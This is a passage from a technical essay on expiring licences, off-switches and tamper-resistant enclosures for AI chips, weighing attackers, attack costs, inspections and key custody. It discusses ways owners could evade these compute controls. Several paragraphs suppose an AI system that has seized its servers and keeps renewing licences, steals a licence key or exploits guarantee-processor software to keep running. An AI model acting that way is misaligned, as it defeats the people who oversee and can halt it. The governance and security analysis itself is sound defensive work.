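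O'Gara and colleagues point out that an expired chip could instead limit a single function, such as memory transfers, and leave the others alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a variant for treaties, in which chips regularly send certificates that help account for their computing. A chip that didn't receive confirmation in time would lose some of its functions.

Intel is quietly discontinuing On Demand, the commercial programme that RAND compared with its own scheme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. On Demand was a mild precedent, because a processor without a licence still worked and lacked only some extra features.

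### Halting speed and outages

Suppose that all chips have seven-day licences, that each chip renews only when its licence expires, and that the expiry times are spread evenly over the week. If the authoriser refuses all renewals, one-seventh of the chips stop each day. The average chip keeps running for three and a half days and the last one for seven. A job that uses 1,000 chips together would be disrupted much sooner, because it would lose a chip about every ten minutes and the owner would have to keep rearranging the work around the chips that had stopped.

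An accidental outage has the same effect as a refusal, because in both cases no licence arrives. If the authoriser's service fails for a day, one-seventh of the chips with seven-day licences stop, as do all the chips with one-day licences.

Owners can protect themselves against outages by renewing early, but this also slows a deliberate halt. If a licence lasts *L* days and the owner renews it every *r* days, each chip always has at least *L* − *r* days left, so an outage shorter than that does no harm. If renewals are refused, the average chip runs for another *L* − *r*/2 days and the last one for *L* days.

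| Licence length | Renewal | Longest harmless outage | Average chip stops after | Last chip stops after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | At expiry | None | 12 hours | 1 day |
| 7 days | At expiry | None | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| 7 days | Every day | 6 days | 6.5 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | Every 7 days | 23 days | 26.5 days | 30 days |

No matter how the authoriser sets these numbers, chips that can keep running through a six-day outage can also run for at least six days after it refuses to renew their licences. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licences that last for days, to allow time to restore communication by other means, such as a satellite link or a courier.

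The owner might also be able to delay the halt by holding back a renewal. A block could send out a nonce while its allowance was still full, and the owner could keep the signed reply until the allowance had almost run out. Seven-day licences would then let a chip run for up to 14 days after a refusal. A designer could prevent this by making each nonce expire after, say, an hour, but air-gapped sites would need a longer limit.

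### Counting work or counting time

These examples assume that the allowance measures time. The security blocks count operations instead, so their allowance falls only when the chip is working.

If unused allowance carries over from one licence to the next, the owner can stockpile it. Suppose each weekly licence covers a week of work at full speed, but the owner uses only 40% of it. After a year, the chip would have enough allowance left for about 31 weeks at full speed, so it could keep running for months after the authoriser refused to renew. The chip would lose this reserve if it lost power, but an owner who was stockpiling would take care to keep it switched on.

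The published rules for the allowance don't include a maximum, but the design needs one. If the maximum were one week of full-speed work, a block that was already full would gain nothing from another licence. The owner could then never have more than a week's work in reserve, apart from any signed reply held back for later.

Even with a cap, an allowance measured in operations doesn't set a date by which the chip must stop. A chip running at one-tenth of full speed could make a week's allowance last ten weeks. That may be acceptable under a treaty on AI training, where the aim is to limit total computation. It is less acceptable in an emergency, because a dangerous system might do great harm with very little computation.

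A licence that lasts for a fixed period expires on a set date, but the chip then needs a clock that the owner can't slow down or turn back. The clock must also keep running while the chip is off, unless the chip loses any remaining licensed time whenever it powers down.

As a compromise, Petrie's 2024 design measures a chip's use by counting clock cycles. All AI chips can count cycles, the count is a close proxy for the time a chip is in use, and a chip with several clocks could compare the clocks to detect tampering. The paper's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about 6.8 days at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for a data-centre GPU. The owner could make the licence last twice as long by running the chip at half that speed.

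The firmware version has another stockpiling problem, because owners can save unused licences for later. Petrie suggests that before regulators issue more licences, they ask for a signed report from the chip showing that it has used its earlier ones.

### Refusing the right chips

The authoriser also needs to know which chips it is renewing. In the main circuit design, a request is a batch of random numbers (nonces). The blocks contain no secrets for an attacker to extract, but without a secret they can't sign the request to prove which chip it came from. A company with 1,000 lawful chips could therefore add the nonces from 50 smuggled chips to its requests and pass on the licences. The authoriser might notice the extra requests, but lawful chips also make extra requests when they restart.

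A secret key in each chip would help tie a licence to that chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes alternative blocks that each share a secret key with the authoriser. The authoriser would then have to know which block it was answering. The firmware version instead puts the chip's identity number in the licence. To keep a smuggled chip running, someone would have to keep applying for its licences while pretending still to have it. Petrie recommends unannounced inspections to catch this. The regulator could then stop issuing licences for any missing chips.

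*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that chips might have to report their location or activity before renewing their licences. An authoriser could then refuse to renew the licence of a smuggled chip that couldn't show it was in a permitted country, and the chip would run out of allowance without anyone having to find it.

### Hospitals and other critical users

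A hospital might come to rely on AI chips to read scans. Those chips could stop working because of a clerical error, a failure at the authoriser or a fault in the security blocks, even though the hospital had done nothing wrong.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that approval could be automatic in normal times. The hospital would then not have to wait for an official's decision, but its chips would still stop if the renewal service was down for too long. Longer licences would give it more protection, but the authoriser could not stop those chips quickly, so companies that wanted to avoid a quick halt would try to be classed as critical users. A special licence is also hard to apply when the hospital rents cloud computing, since a different customer may be using the same chip an hour later.

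It may be better to exempt many of these users. O'Gara and colleagues propose applying such controls only to the highest-risk hardware, so a hospital running a modest model could probably use exempt chips. Petrie and colleagues also describe licences for particular activities, such as a single training run. An authoriser could refuse permission for that run while the chip continued its other work, but this would need much more complex hardware than an off-switch.

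Natural disasters are harder to deal with because a storm or an earthquake can cut off electricity and communications at the same time. In the circuit version, the chips would have no allowance when the generators started, and the hospital would have no quick way to request more. The firmware version works better here because a chip can restart with a stored licence. The hospital could keep several licences in reserve, but the authoriser would then take longer to halt the chips if it ever needed to.

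### Air-gapped and classified sites

An air-gapped site can use either version, but the firmware version is much more convenient. The operator can send the regulator a list of chip identity numbers, even by email, then bring in many licences on one drive. The circuit version needs a two-way exchange for every renewal, because the authoriser can't sign a nonce before the block has generated it. With weekly licences, staff would have to carry files out of the building and back at least 52 times a year.

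Security officers would worry about what else was in those files. The paper's estimate of about 10 kilobytes per request is roughly right for 1,000 blocks, whose nonces would take up 16 kilobytes. With 10,000 blocks, the nonces would take up 160 kilobytes per chip, or 16 gigabytes each time a site with 100,000 chips renewed all its licences.

Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes. If every nonce secretly carried part of the model, daily renewals could leak all of it in about 51 days. The operator couldn't detect this by inspecting the files, because well-encrypted data looks like random numbers.

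This theft would, however, require someone to tamper with the chip's design or manufacture so that the blocks themselves leaked the data. If malicious software on the servers replaced the nonces with stolen data, the licences that came back would not match the blocks' real nonces, and the chips would stop. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for tampering. The version that makes nonces from an identity number and a count would also help, because an operator could predict every number in the file and check that the file contained nothing else.

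The number of nonces in even an honest request shows roughly how many chips a site is using, which may itself be secret at a military laboratory. O'Gara and colleagues warn that putting such mechanisms on government chips could create new opportunities for espionage. Under a domestic law, a government could act as the authoriser for its own classified sites, so that the requests never left its control. But this would not satisfy the other parties to a treaty, who would probably care most about military chips.

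### Emergencies

Seven days is a long time to wait for a dangerous AI system to stop. An authoriser that saw trouble coming could start issuing one-day licences instead, and chips that had been renewing weekly would all be on the shorter cycle within a week. This would help only if there was some warning, because the authoriser couldn't shorten licences it had already issued.

In a sudden emergency, the authoriser could ask cooperating data centres to shut down immediately, and wait for the licences to expire at the others. Cutting the power would also be more effective than it is with ordinary chips. In the circuit version, an interruption of a few seconds would reduce every chip's allowance to zero, unless backup power kept the chips running. Power could then return to the rest of the building at once, while the AI chips stayed idle until the authoriser renewed their licences.

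Expiring licences don't help until someone notices the problem. An AI system that had taken control of its servers could keep sending renewal requests, and an automatic service would keep approving them. If the operators took three weeks to realise what had happened, a seven-day licence renewed just before then could let the system run for a fourth week.

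## Whether the chip will obey in its owner's hands

Expiring licences give an unwilling owner a strong reason to attack the lock inside the chip, and the lock must withstand those attacks in a building the owner controls.

### What possession gives the owner

The owner of a machine has months alone with it, while an outsider might get a few minutes. The owner can also buy or hire any laboratory equipment on the market and, with a few hundred identical chips, can ruin several while learning how they work.

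*TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper about protecting data on rented computers, notes that these physical attacks require access to the machine, so tightly guarded data centres resist them well. Guards may not protect a kill switch, because they may work for the chip owner who wants to disable it.

Some of the tools for tampering with chips are getting cheaper, according to O'Gara and colleagues, including scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can add or remove tiny amounts of material. Chipmakers use similar techniques to diagnose faults in their own chips, so the expertise is widespread. But newer chips have smaller parts under more layers of wiring, which makes a particular circuit harder to find and alter.

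The owner's time is also limited. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip has a working life of about three years. If an attack took two years to develop, the oldest chips would have only a year of use left, and the manufacturer might fix the weakness in the next generation.

### Companies, covert groups and states

Ansari sorts the likely attackers into three levels. The lowest is a company that wants to avoid licence fees or reporting rules. It will mostly look for mistakes in the software. Petrie and Aarne (2025) observe in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that physical tampering is riskier for a company because an employee might report it. That risk doesn't always deter companies. Dozens of Volkswagen employees helped make technical changes that let its cars wrongly pass emissions tests.

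A well-funded covert group might also attack the hardware of selected chips with commercially available equipment. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* treats such a group as the main adversary, giving the example of a secret project with $1 billion. Its design is meant to stop anyone from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. For that many chips, the project could spend $100,000 on each, which is probably several times the chip's price. The lock can therefore be imperfect as long as it is very expensive to defeat.

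A state's laboratories can work out a chip's whole design, and the state may also have influence over the companies that design or make the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a state cheating secretly on a treaty might assign hundreds of specialists to the task, and that a state breaking it openly might assign thousands.

An AI system that has taken over its servers doesn't fit any of these levels, because it might be better than any company at finding software flaws but probably couldn't tamper with the hardware.

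### The main kinds of attack

For a kill switch, the most important difference between attacks is how much work the attacker has to repeat for each new chip.

| Kind of attack | Result | Work needed for each further chip |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | The chip's own code accepts something it should refuse | Almost none |
| Induced fault | A disturbance makes a check give the wrong answer | Some, because someone has to treat each chip |
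| Circuit editing | Altered wiring bypasses the check | A great deal |
| Secret extraction | The attacker learns a key stored in the chip | Almost none if chips share the key, otherwise a great deal |
| Compromised manufacture | The chip leaves the factory with a hidden way around the lock | None |

Escaping a licensing system may require unlocking thousands or even millions of devices, as Petrie and Aarne note, whereas stealing a model may require breaking into only one. Ansari concludes that editing chips one at a time is economically implausible at that scale, even for a state, and that states pose a more serious threat through compromised manufacture.

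This is probably right about circuit editing, but less delicate physical work can be done on an industrial scale. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines rebuilding consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. A business like that might soon defeat a lock that could be removed by replacing a component.

### A firmware lock

A licence check in the firmware relies on secure boot to block unsigned firmware. The check runs on the chip itself, so the owner can't easily intercept its signals.

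Much depends on a single check of the firmware's signature. If an induced fault makes that check pass when it should fail, the chip may load unsigned firmware, which need not require a licence. Petrie and Aarne describe this as the most common physical attack on secure boot. A common defence is to repeat important steps and compare the results. But according to a RAND report quoted by Ansari, the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", because Nvidia designed them for cloud computing, where the customer does not operate the data centre.

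Nvidia has tried before to restrict what buyers do with their chips, in that case so that cryptocurrency miners would leave gaming cards for gamers. In February 2021, Wuebbling's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the drivers for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve the mining speed. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (2021) warned that miners would have to break only one driver to remove the limit from every card.

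One of Nvidia's own developer drivers removed the Ethereum mining limiter from some RTX 3060 cards by mistake, although the company had insisted that the limiter wasn't just "a driver thing" (TechSpot, *Nvidia removes driver that bypassed the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter*). A repaired version covered only cards shipped from mid-May 2021 (AnandTech, *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, 2021). In 2022 the mining company NiceHash restored full speed on most of the limited cards (TechPowerUp, *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*). It then recovered 90% of normal speed on the two models with the newest limiter (TechPowerUp, *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs*, 2022).

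A licence check is simpler than the mining limiter and should be harder to evade, but accidentally releasing signed firmware without the check would be just as damaging. Every chip that accepted that firmware would run without a licence. The manufacturer could publish a corrected version and use rollback protection to block the faulty one, but this would work only on chips whose owners installed the correction.

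### How confidential computing has held up

Confidential computing, which protects a cloud customer's data from the company that runs the machine, is a better guide to the security of current server hardware. The processor encrypts the data in memory and signs evidence of which software it has loaded. Nvidia has extended this to its GPUs. Ansari wrote that support for several GPUs working together was still missing, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between them.

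Researchers have broken several versions of this protection since 2025:

- *TEE.fail*, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue disclosed in October 2025, used a physical attack on memory to extract secrets from recent Intel and AMD servers.
- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from an older AMD server processor.
- De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used a small hardware device to forge the evidence that an Intel server sends to prove it is secure.
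- XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how its researchers forged similar evidence on AMD servers using software alone.

The companies have not promised to stop the physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for the October 2025 finding because physical attacks are outside the product's scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also considers them out of scope. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's GPU version, excludes sophisticated physical attacks. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers accepted weaker physical protection to gain speed.

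These attacks exposed data or produced false evidence, but none made a locked chip run. A licence check that needs only a public key would have no secret for an attacker to extract. The attacks are more worrying for schemes in which the authoriser relies on the chip's signed reports of its location or past use. They also show that university researchers, without the resources of a state, can defeat protections in widely used server processors.

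### Thousands of locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* avoids relying on a single decision by spreading it across thousands of security blocks. The paper estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5% of an H100, or 400 million of its 80 billion transistors. This assumes that transistors take up as much space in a security block as elsewhere on the chip, which is close enough for a rough estimate. The figure of 40,000 transistors per block is less certain. A compact circuit for checking signatures has about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. That leaves about 4,000 for everything else, including the random-number generator, the usage allowance and the work that the block controls.

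Ansari thinks this is tight. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that they need extra circuits to detect induced faults and to stop secrets leaking through changes in power use. The objection applies only partly to the main design, whose blocks contain no secrets to leak but would still need to detect faults. The alternative blocks that share a secret key with the authoriser would need both kinds of protection.

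Even a large error might be tolerable. If each block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up 2.5% of the chip, or the designer could fit 2,000 of them into the original 0.5%. Placing the blocks may be harder. According to the paper, so many blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout, and a flaw in them could stop a legitimate owner from using the chip.

### Does redundancy favour the defender?

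*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* argues that its design reverses the usual problem in computer security, where an attacker often needs to find only one way in while the defender has to close them all. It says the attacker has to get past every block without damaging the chip, but elsewhere it says the attacker would need to disable a majority of blocks. The number would depend on how much of the chip the attacker could do without, and manufacturers already sell processors with some faulty sections switched off.

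Suppose an attacker has to edit 5,000 blocks on each chip, and one failed edit ruins the chip. If each edit succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chip survives with probability *p*⁵⁰⁰⁰.

| Chance that each edit succeeds | Chance that the chip survives | Chips needed to get 10,000 working |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.5 × 10⁻²² | More than anyone could make |
| 99.9% | 0.67% | About 1.5 million |
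| 99.99% | 61% | About 16,500 |

Redundancy therefore works extremely well against an attack that fails once in a hundred attempts, and very well against one that fails once in a thousand. If the attack fails only once in ten thousand attempts, most chips survive and the attacker's main obstacle is time. At one edit a minute, each chip would take about three and a half days, so 100 machines would need almost a year to unlock 10,000 chips, even if every chip survived.

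A rich state might accept that, but both assumptions favor the attacker. According to the paper, the smallest features of advanced AI chips are finer than most common ion-beam tools can resolve. It also recommends putting each block's security circuits next to the circuits they control, so that a careless edit would damage both. Petrie's claim holds well when an attacker has to repeat the edit on each of 10,000 chips. It's weaker when the attacker needs only a few working chips and has many to spare, but the design isn't meant to stop that kind of attack.

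The claim fails if one discovery defeats all the blocks. 10,000 blocks with the same design flaw offer no more protection than one. Induced faults could also be a problem if a single disturbance affected many blocks at once. The paper proposes that blocks make their checks at random times and cancel their usage allowance if they detect interference.

The lock would also fail if the chip had a path for data or calculations that no security block controlled. An attacker could then write software that used only that path. The software might run slowly, but it would work on every chip of the same model and cost nothing to copy. The paper proposes auditing the layout to make sure that several blocks control each path. This would be hard on a chip with 80 billion transistors, and the auditors would have to get it right before manufacture, because nobody can rewire the chips afterwards.

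Using several kinds of block reduces the risk of a shared mistake. One version doesn't use cryptography at all. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authoriser a copy. When the block needs a licence, it asks for 50 of those bits, chosen at random. If it does this 100 times over five years, the replies reveal at most:

100 × 50 = 5,000 bits.

An attacker who had recorded them all would know about half the answer to the next request and would have to guess the other 25 bits. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible combinations, so if the block allowed one attempt a second, trying them all would take just over a year. That is a typical figure, and some requests would take less time because they include more of the bits already revealed. But an attacker would need a separate set of secrets for every such block, and a flaw in the signature method wouldn't help.

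Variety doesn't protect against an unguarded path and may not protect against a dishonest manufacturer. Taking apart a sample of finished chips could help, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that hidden changes become harder to find as chips become more complex.

### A sealed enclosure

Petrie and colleagues call their sealed design flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor, the guarantee processor, which checks the data going in and out and can block the chip if a licence expires or a job breaks the rules. The enclosure stops the owner from wiring around the guarantee processor.

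The guarantee processor can be small and simple compared with the AI chip, so outsiders could inspect its whole design. Its position has a cost, however, because it has to keep up with the chip's traffic. Ansari calls the effect on performance an open question. Petrie and Aarne do estimate one part of it, the encryption of an H100's fast links to other GPUs. These carry 900 gigabytes a second, and encrypting each byte takes about 75 operations, on a chip capable of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second:

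(900 × 10⁹ × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4%.

Dedicated encryption circuits could probably reduce this.

The enclosure would work like an alarm. A fine mesh of conductors runs through its walls, and a circuit constantly measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills through it. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, unusual voltages and sudden changes in temperature. A battery keeps the system working when the owner disconnects the power.

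When the alarm goes off, the device can erase its secrets, including the private key that it uses to sign reports. This is enough to stop the owner producing false reports with that key. It doesn't necessarily stop the AI chip from calculating, so a lock also needs a way to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne describe three:

- A capacitor could release a burst of high voltage into critical circuits, which designers could add without changing the main chip.
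- Thousands or millions of tiny one-time switches, called antifuses, could permanently change the chip's settings so that it no longer works. Manufacturers would have to build these into the chip.
- A reactive coating, nanothermite, could destroy important parts of the chip with heat. This is more experimental.

Another option is a physically unclonable function, which derives a secret key from tiny variations in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes those variations and so destroys the key. If the key protected firmware that the chip needed, an opened chip would no longer start. But Petrie and Aarne point out that one employee of the manufacturer could leak an unprotected copy of the firmware, which might work on every opened chip.

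AI chips are difficult to seal because their heat has to escape through the enclosure. Nvidia's B200 can give off 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. Air cooling needs holes, which an attacker might use, and liquid cooling needs pipes through the enclosure wall or a heat exchanger built into it.

The chips also break down. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops. Staff normally replace a faulty part, but they couldn't open a sealed unit. A larger enclosure could hold spare chips, though an attacker who opened it would gain many chips at once.

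False alarms could be just as damaging, particularly if the alarm destroyed the chip. If each enclosure averaged one false alarm every 100 years, a site with 100,000 separately sealed chips would lose about 1,000 a year.

Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at an unknown cost per device. Companies have sold tamper-responsive security devices for decades, and Petrie and Aarne found four on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American government standard. Nobody has publicly broken those four, though researchers did break an older IBM device. Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions of flexHEG may have to compromise on security.

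| | Firmware lock | Security blocks | flexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the lock | A check in the chip's firmware | Thousands of checks in the chip's circuits | A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure |
| What could unlock every chip | A software flaw or a leaked signed version without the check | A flaw common to all blocks, or an unguarded path | A flaw in the guarantee processor or its software |
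| What an attacker would have to repeat for each chip | An induced fault | Thousands of circuit edits | Getting into the enclosure without setting off the alarm |
| Could existing chips have it? | Yes, with the manufacturer's help | No | Possibly, in versions added after manufacture |

Neither hardware design has a working prototype yet. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add new circuits to all leading AI chips, and that these chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in advanced AI development. The total would be 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin work.

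### Why a remote command cannot trigger the alarm

Petrie and colleagues separate the tamper response completely from the guarantee processor, so that no outside message can trigger it. Without that separation, it could be a powerful kill switch, because it can destroy a chip instantly and no later licence would revive it.

Without this separation, anyone who stole the authoriser's key or found a flaw in the guarantee processor might be able to destroy every chip with the device. Replacing the chips could take years. Lapsed licences can also stop many chips, but those chips can start again once the authoriser issues new licences. Buyers, especially foreign governments, would have good reason to refuse hardware that somebody else could destroy remotely.

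The separation means a remote kill switch can use only the reversible part of flexHEG. If investigators learned that a particular chip was in a smuggler's cluster, the authoriser could refuse to renew its licence but couldn't order it to destroy itself. The smuggler could keep the idle chip in case somebody found a way to unlock it or a future government relaxed the rules.

The enclosure gives no protection against an attack that leaves it intact. If a software flaw let the owner take control of the guarantee processor through its ordinary data connection, the sensors would detect nothing and the chip could run without permission. An AI system that controlled the host server would have to attack this way, so against such a system the quality of the guarantee processor's software matters more than the strength of the enclosure.

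A designer could compromise by allowing a remote order to disable the chip permanently only if many separate authorities approved it. This would make misuse less likely, but Petrie and colleagues set out to remove the remote path to the alarm, and the compromise would bring it back.

### Tamper-evident chips and inspections

O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof only if no relevant attacker can tamper with it. By that definition, no available lock is tamper-proof against a state. Ansari argues that a lock need only make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and covert groups, and leave evidence that inspectors can find if a state cheats.

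Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency can't physically prevent a government from doing so, but its seals, cameras and visits make secret diversion risky. Data centres already have cameras, and AI chips could have seals that show when someone has opened the chip. Petrie and Aarne think such seals would be quicker and simpler to build than an enclosure that disables the chip, because they probably wouldn't need a battery or a destructive mechanism.

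Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. Suppose a country has a million sealed chips and has secretly tampered with 10,000 of them, or 1%. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random and always recognise tampering, their chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If inspectors recognise tampering only half the time, they need to check about 600 chips for the same chance of finding it. Petrie and Aarne say that some Cold War seals turned out to be breakable without leaving obvious evidence, but they think it would be difficult to do this secretly to a large share of the chips in a data centre. The owner might instead hide the altered chips and report them lost. That could work for a few dozen chips, but inspectors would probably be suspicious if 10,000 went missing.

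This is a strong case for tamper-evident hardware under a treaty whose members want to stay in it. Such hardware also suits domestic regulation, since a company that broke the seals could face fines or prosecution.

Tamper evidence is much weaker when nobody can inspect the chips, as with a smuggler's cluster. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* focuses on covert groups of this kind, so it aims to prevent tampering rather than reveal it.

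Evidence of tampering helps only once an inspector has seen it, and the chips can keep running until then. If inspections took place every six months, a country that unlocked its chips just after one visit would have almost six months to use them. That is longer than the 54 days of Llama 3.1 405B's training that Meta's records cover.

Seals also don't restrain a government that has decided to break a treaty openly. Ansari acknowledges that the IAEA works only with the consent of its member states. A government could expel the inspectors and have its laboratories work openly on breaking the locks. For this situation, Petrie and Aarne want enclosures that permanently disable the chip before anyone can get around the lock, but they think states can probably defeat this kind of protection today.

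## Who holds the keys, and what happens when they leak or are lost

Anyone with the authoriser's private key could unlock a chip, even if no laboratory could break its lock. An elliptic-curve private key is typically a 32-byte number, short enough to write on one line of paper.

### Theft and loss have opposite effects

An attacker's options and motives for targeting the key depend on whether the chips obey stop signals or need licences that expire.

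| What happens to the private key | Chips that obey a stop signal | Chips that need an expiring licence |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies it | The thief can shut chips down | The thief can keep chips running |
| Somebody destroys every copy | Nobody can shut chips down | Every chip stops once its last licence runs out |

A thief with a stop-signal key could halt other people's chips. Most of those chips would probably belong to law-abiding data centres with open connections, because the switch's intended targets, smugglers and hostile states, are likely to have blocked the signal already.

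A stolen licence key would do those data centres no direct harm, but it would be valuable to people whose licences the authoriser had refused to renew, such as smugglers. The authoriser might not notice the theft for a long time, because a forged licence goes straight from the thief to the chip without passing through the authoriser's systems. Theft of a stop-signal key is easier to notice once the thief uses it, because chips suddenly halt. In Petrie's firmware design, each chip records the numbers of the licences it has used, so an inspector with access to the chip might find one that the authoriser never issued.

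An attacker who wanted to stop chips under a licensing system would try to destroy the key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that losing every copy would permanently disable the chips. With seven-day licences, every chip would stop within a week unless the authoriser restored a backup in time. A hostile state might try to shut down a rival's AI industry this way, and a careless administrator could cause the same shutdown by accident.

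An AI system that had taken over its servers could use a licence key, as a smuggler could, to keep its chips running without the authoriser's approval. It might also be good at stealing one if the authoriser's signing computers were online.

### What secrets the chip contains

In a public-key design, an attacker who imaged every transistor on the chip would learn only the public key, which does not need to be secret.

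A flexHEG device would also hold the private key that signs its reports. A thief who got this key before the tamper alarm wiped it could forge that device's reports but couldn't sign licences.

In shared-secret designs, the chip and the authoriser hold the same secret. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests two such designs in case the mathematics behind public-key cryptography fails. In one, each block shares a 256-bit key with the authoriser and uses the AES-256 cipher to check replies. In the other, each block compares stored bits without any cryptography. In both, anyone who reads the secret out of a block can license that block, so the paper proposes giving every block a different secret.

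The authoriser then has a great many secrets to protect. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks of the AES kind, the authoriser's copies would take up:

1,000,000 × 10,000 × 32 bytes = 320 gigabytes.

The kind without cryptography stores 10,000 bits in each block, so the total would be 12.5 terabytes. The factory that programs the secrets could also keep a copy. A designer could save space by calculating every block's secret from one master key and the block's number, but anyone who stole the master key could then license every chip.

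### Generating and storing the key

The authoriser would normally generate its private key inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs messages with a key without releasing it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends certified modules, strict physical access controls and encrypted backups in several places. Each backup makes accidental loss less likely but gives a thief another copy to steal, and the authoriser must also protect the keys that decrypt the backups.

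The module's manufacturer gains some power at this stage, because it could guess the key if the module's random-number generator were predictable. Ordinary elliptic-curve signing also needs a new secret random number for each signature, and if the signer ever repeats one, an outsider can work out the private key from the signatures. Sony made this mistake with the PlayStation 3, and in December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed that it could recover Sony's signing key without breaking into the company. An authoriser that issued 36 trillion licences would have many more chances to make the same mistake, though newer signing methods avoid it by calculating the number from the message.

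A hardware security module (HSM) prevents people from copying the key but not from misusing it. An intruder who controls the computer connected to the module can send it requests and collect genuine signatures. The authoriser might limit the damage by capping how many licences the module signs per day, or by requiring a second person to approve any new chip.

Staff could do the same without breaking in. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose rules for protecting advanced AI models from the most capable states. They assume an adversary comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They would sort staff into five levels of sensitivity and require two people to authorise critical operations, but they are unsure whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help. Their standard is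 for model developers, but a key that could license every AI chip would probably attract the same adversaries.

Physically limiting how fast data can leave the rooms that hold a model's weights is one of the strongest protections proposed for them, but it wouldn't protect a key. The limit is meant to stop a thief from taking the weights out even if every other defence fails, and it relies on a large model's weights taking up hundreds of gigabytes. A 32-byte private key is smaller than a single signature, so any connection that can send out licences can also leak the key.

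The authoriser must also decide where to run the service. A cloud operator that only passes on its own requests and licences can't forge them. But if the authoriser rents its signing computers from that operator, the operator's staff may be able to access the equipment that approves licences. The largest cloud companies own many AI chips, so the authoriser could depend on a company it is supposed to control.

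### Placing the public key in the chip

The public key doesn't have to be secret, but someone must make sure the chip holds the right one. The main design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* stores the key in mask ROM, memory whose contents are part of the circuit pattern the factory prints on the chip. The alternative is to write the key into antifuses after manufacture, which leaves more room for a mistake or deliberate substitution.

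The chip designer, its contractors or the factory might replace the authoriser's public key with their own, or add a second key that the blocks also accept. Auditors could detect a replacement fairly easily by taking apart a few chips and comparing the key with the published one. An extra key hidden elsewhere in the circuits would be much harder to find.

The factory also has to test each chip before selling it. Because a locked chip can't do any calculations, the factory would need either real licences or a test mode that bypasses the lock. If somebody could turn that test mode back on after the sale, it would be as useful to a smuggler as a stolen key.

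In the firmware version, the manufacturer has its own private key for signing firmware. A thief with that key could sign firmware with no licence check, even if the regulator kept the licence key safe. FlexHEG has a similar weak point, because whoever can sign updates can change the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest this power could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

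### Signing licences at scale

A million chips might need 230,000 signatures a second, too many for any committee to consider individually, so computers would have to approve almost all of them automatically.

If the authoriser's service issues licences for any chip on an approved list, the people who maintain that list would have much of the key's power without having the key. If a corrupt official added 500 smuggled chips to the list, the service would issue valid licences for them.

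A designer could greatly reduce the number of signatures by using a hash tree, which combines short fingerprints of many pieces of data (hashes) into one. Each chip would combine the nonces from all its blocks, the authoriser would sign the single result, and each block would check that its own nonce was included. The authoriser would then need to make only about 23 signatures a second. That would make it much easier to have several key holders sign each licence, although their computers would still do the signing.

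### Requiring several key holders

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes protecting the key against theft by requiring a quorum of several independent parties to use it. A larger quorum makes the key harder to steal but increases the risk that too few parties will be able to use it if some lose their access.

For illustration, suppose there are five holders. In a given year each has a 5% chance of being compromised and a separate 5% chance of being unavailable, and what happens to one has no effect on the others. If any three can sign, a thief needs at least three of them. The chance of that is:

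10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

There are 10 ways to choose three holders from five. The authoriser cannot sign if at least three holders are unavailable, which has the same probability.

| Holders required | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the authoriser can't sign |
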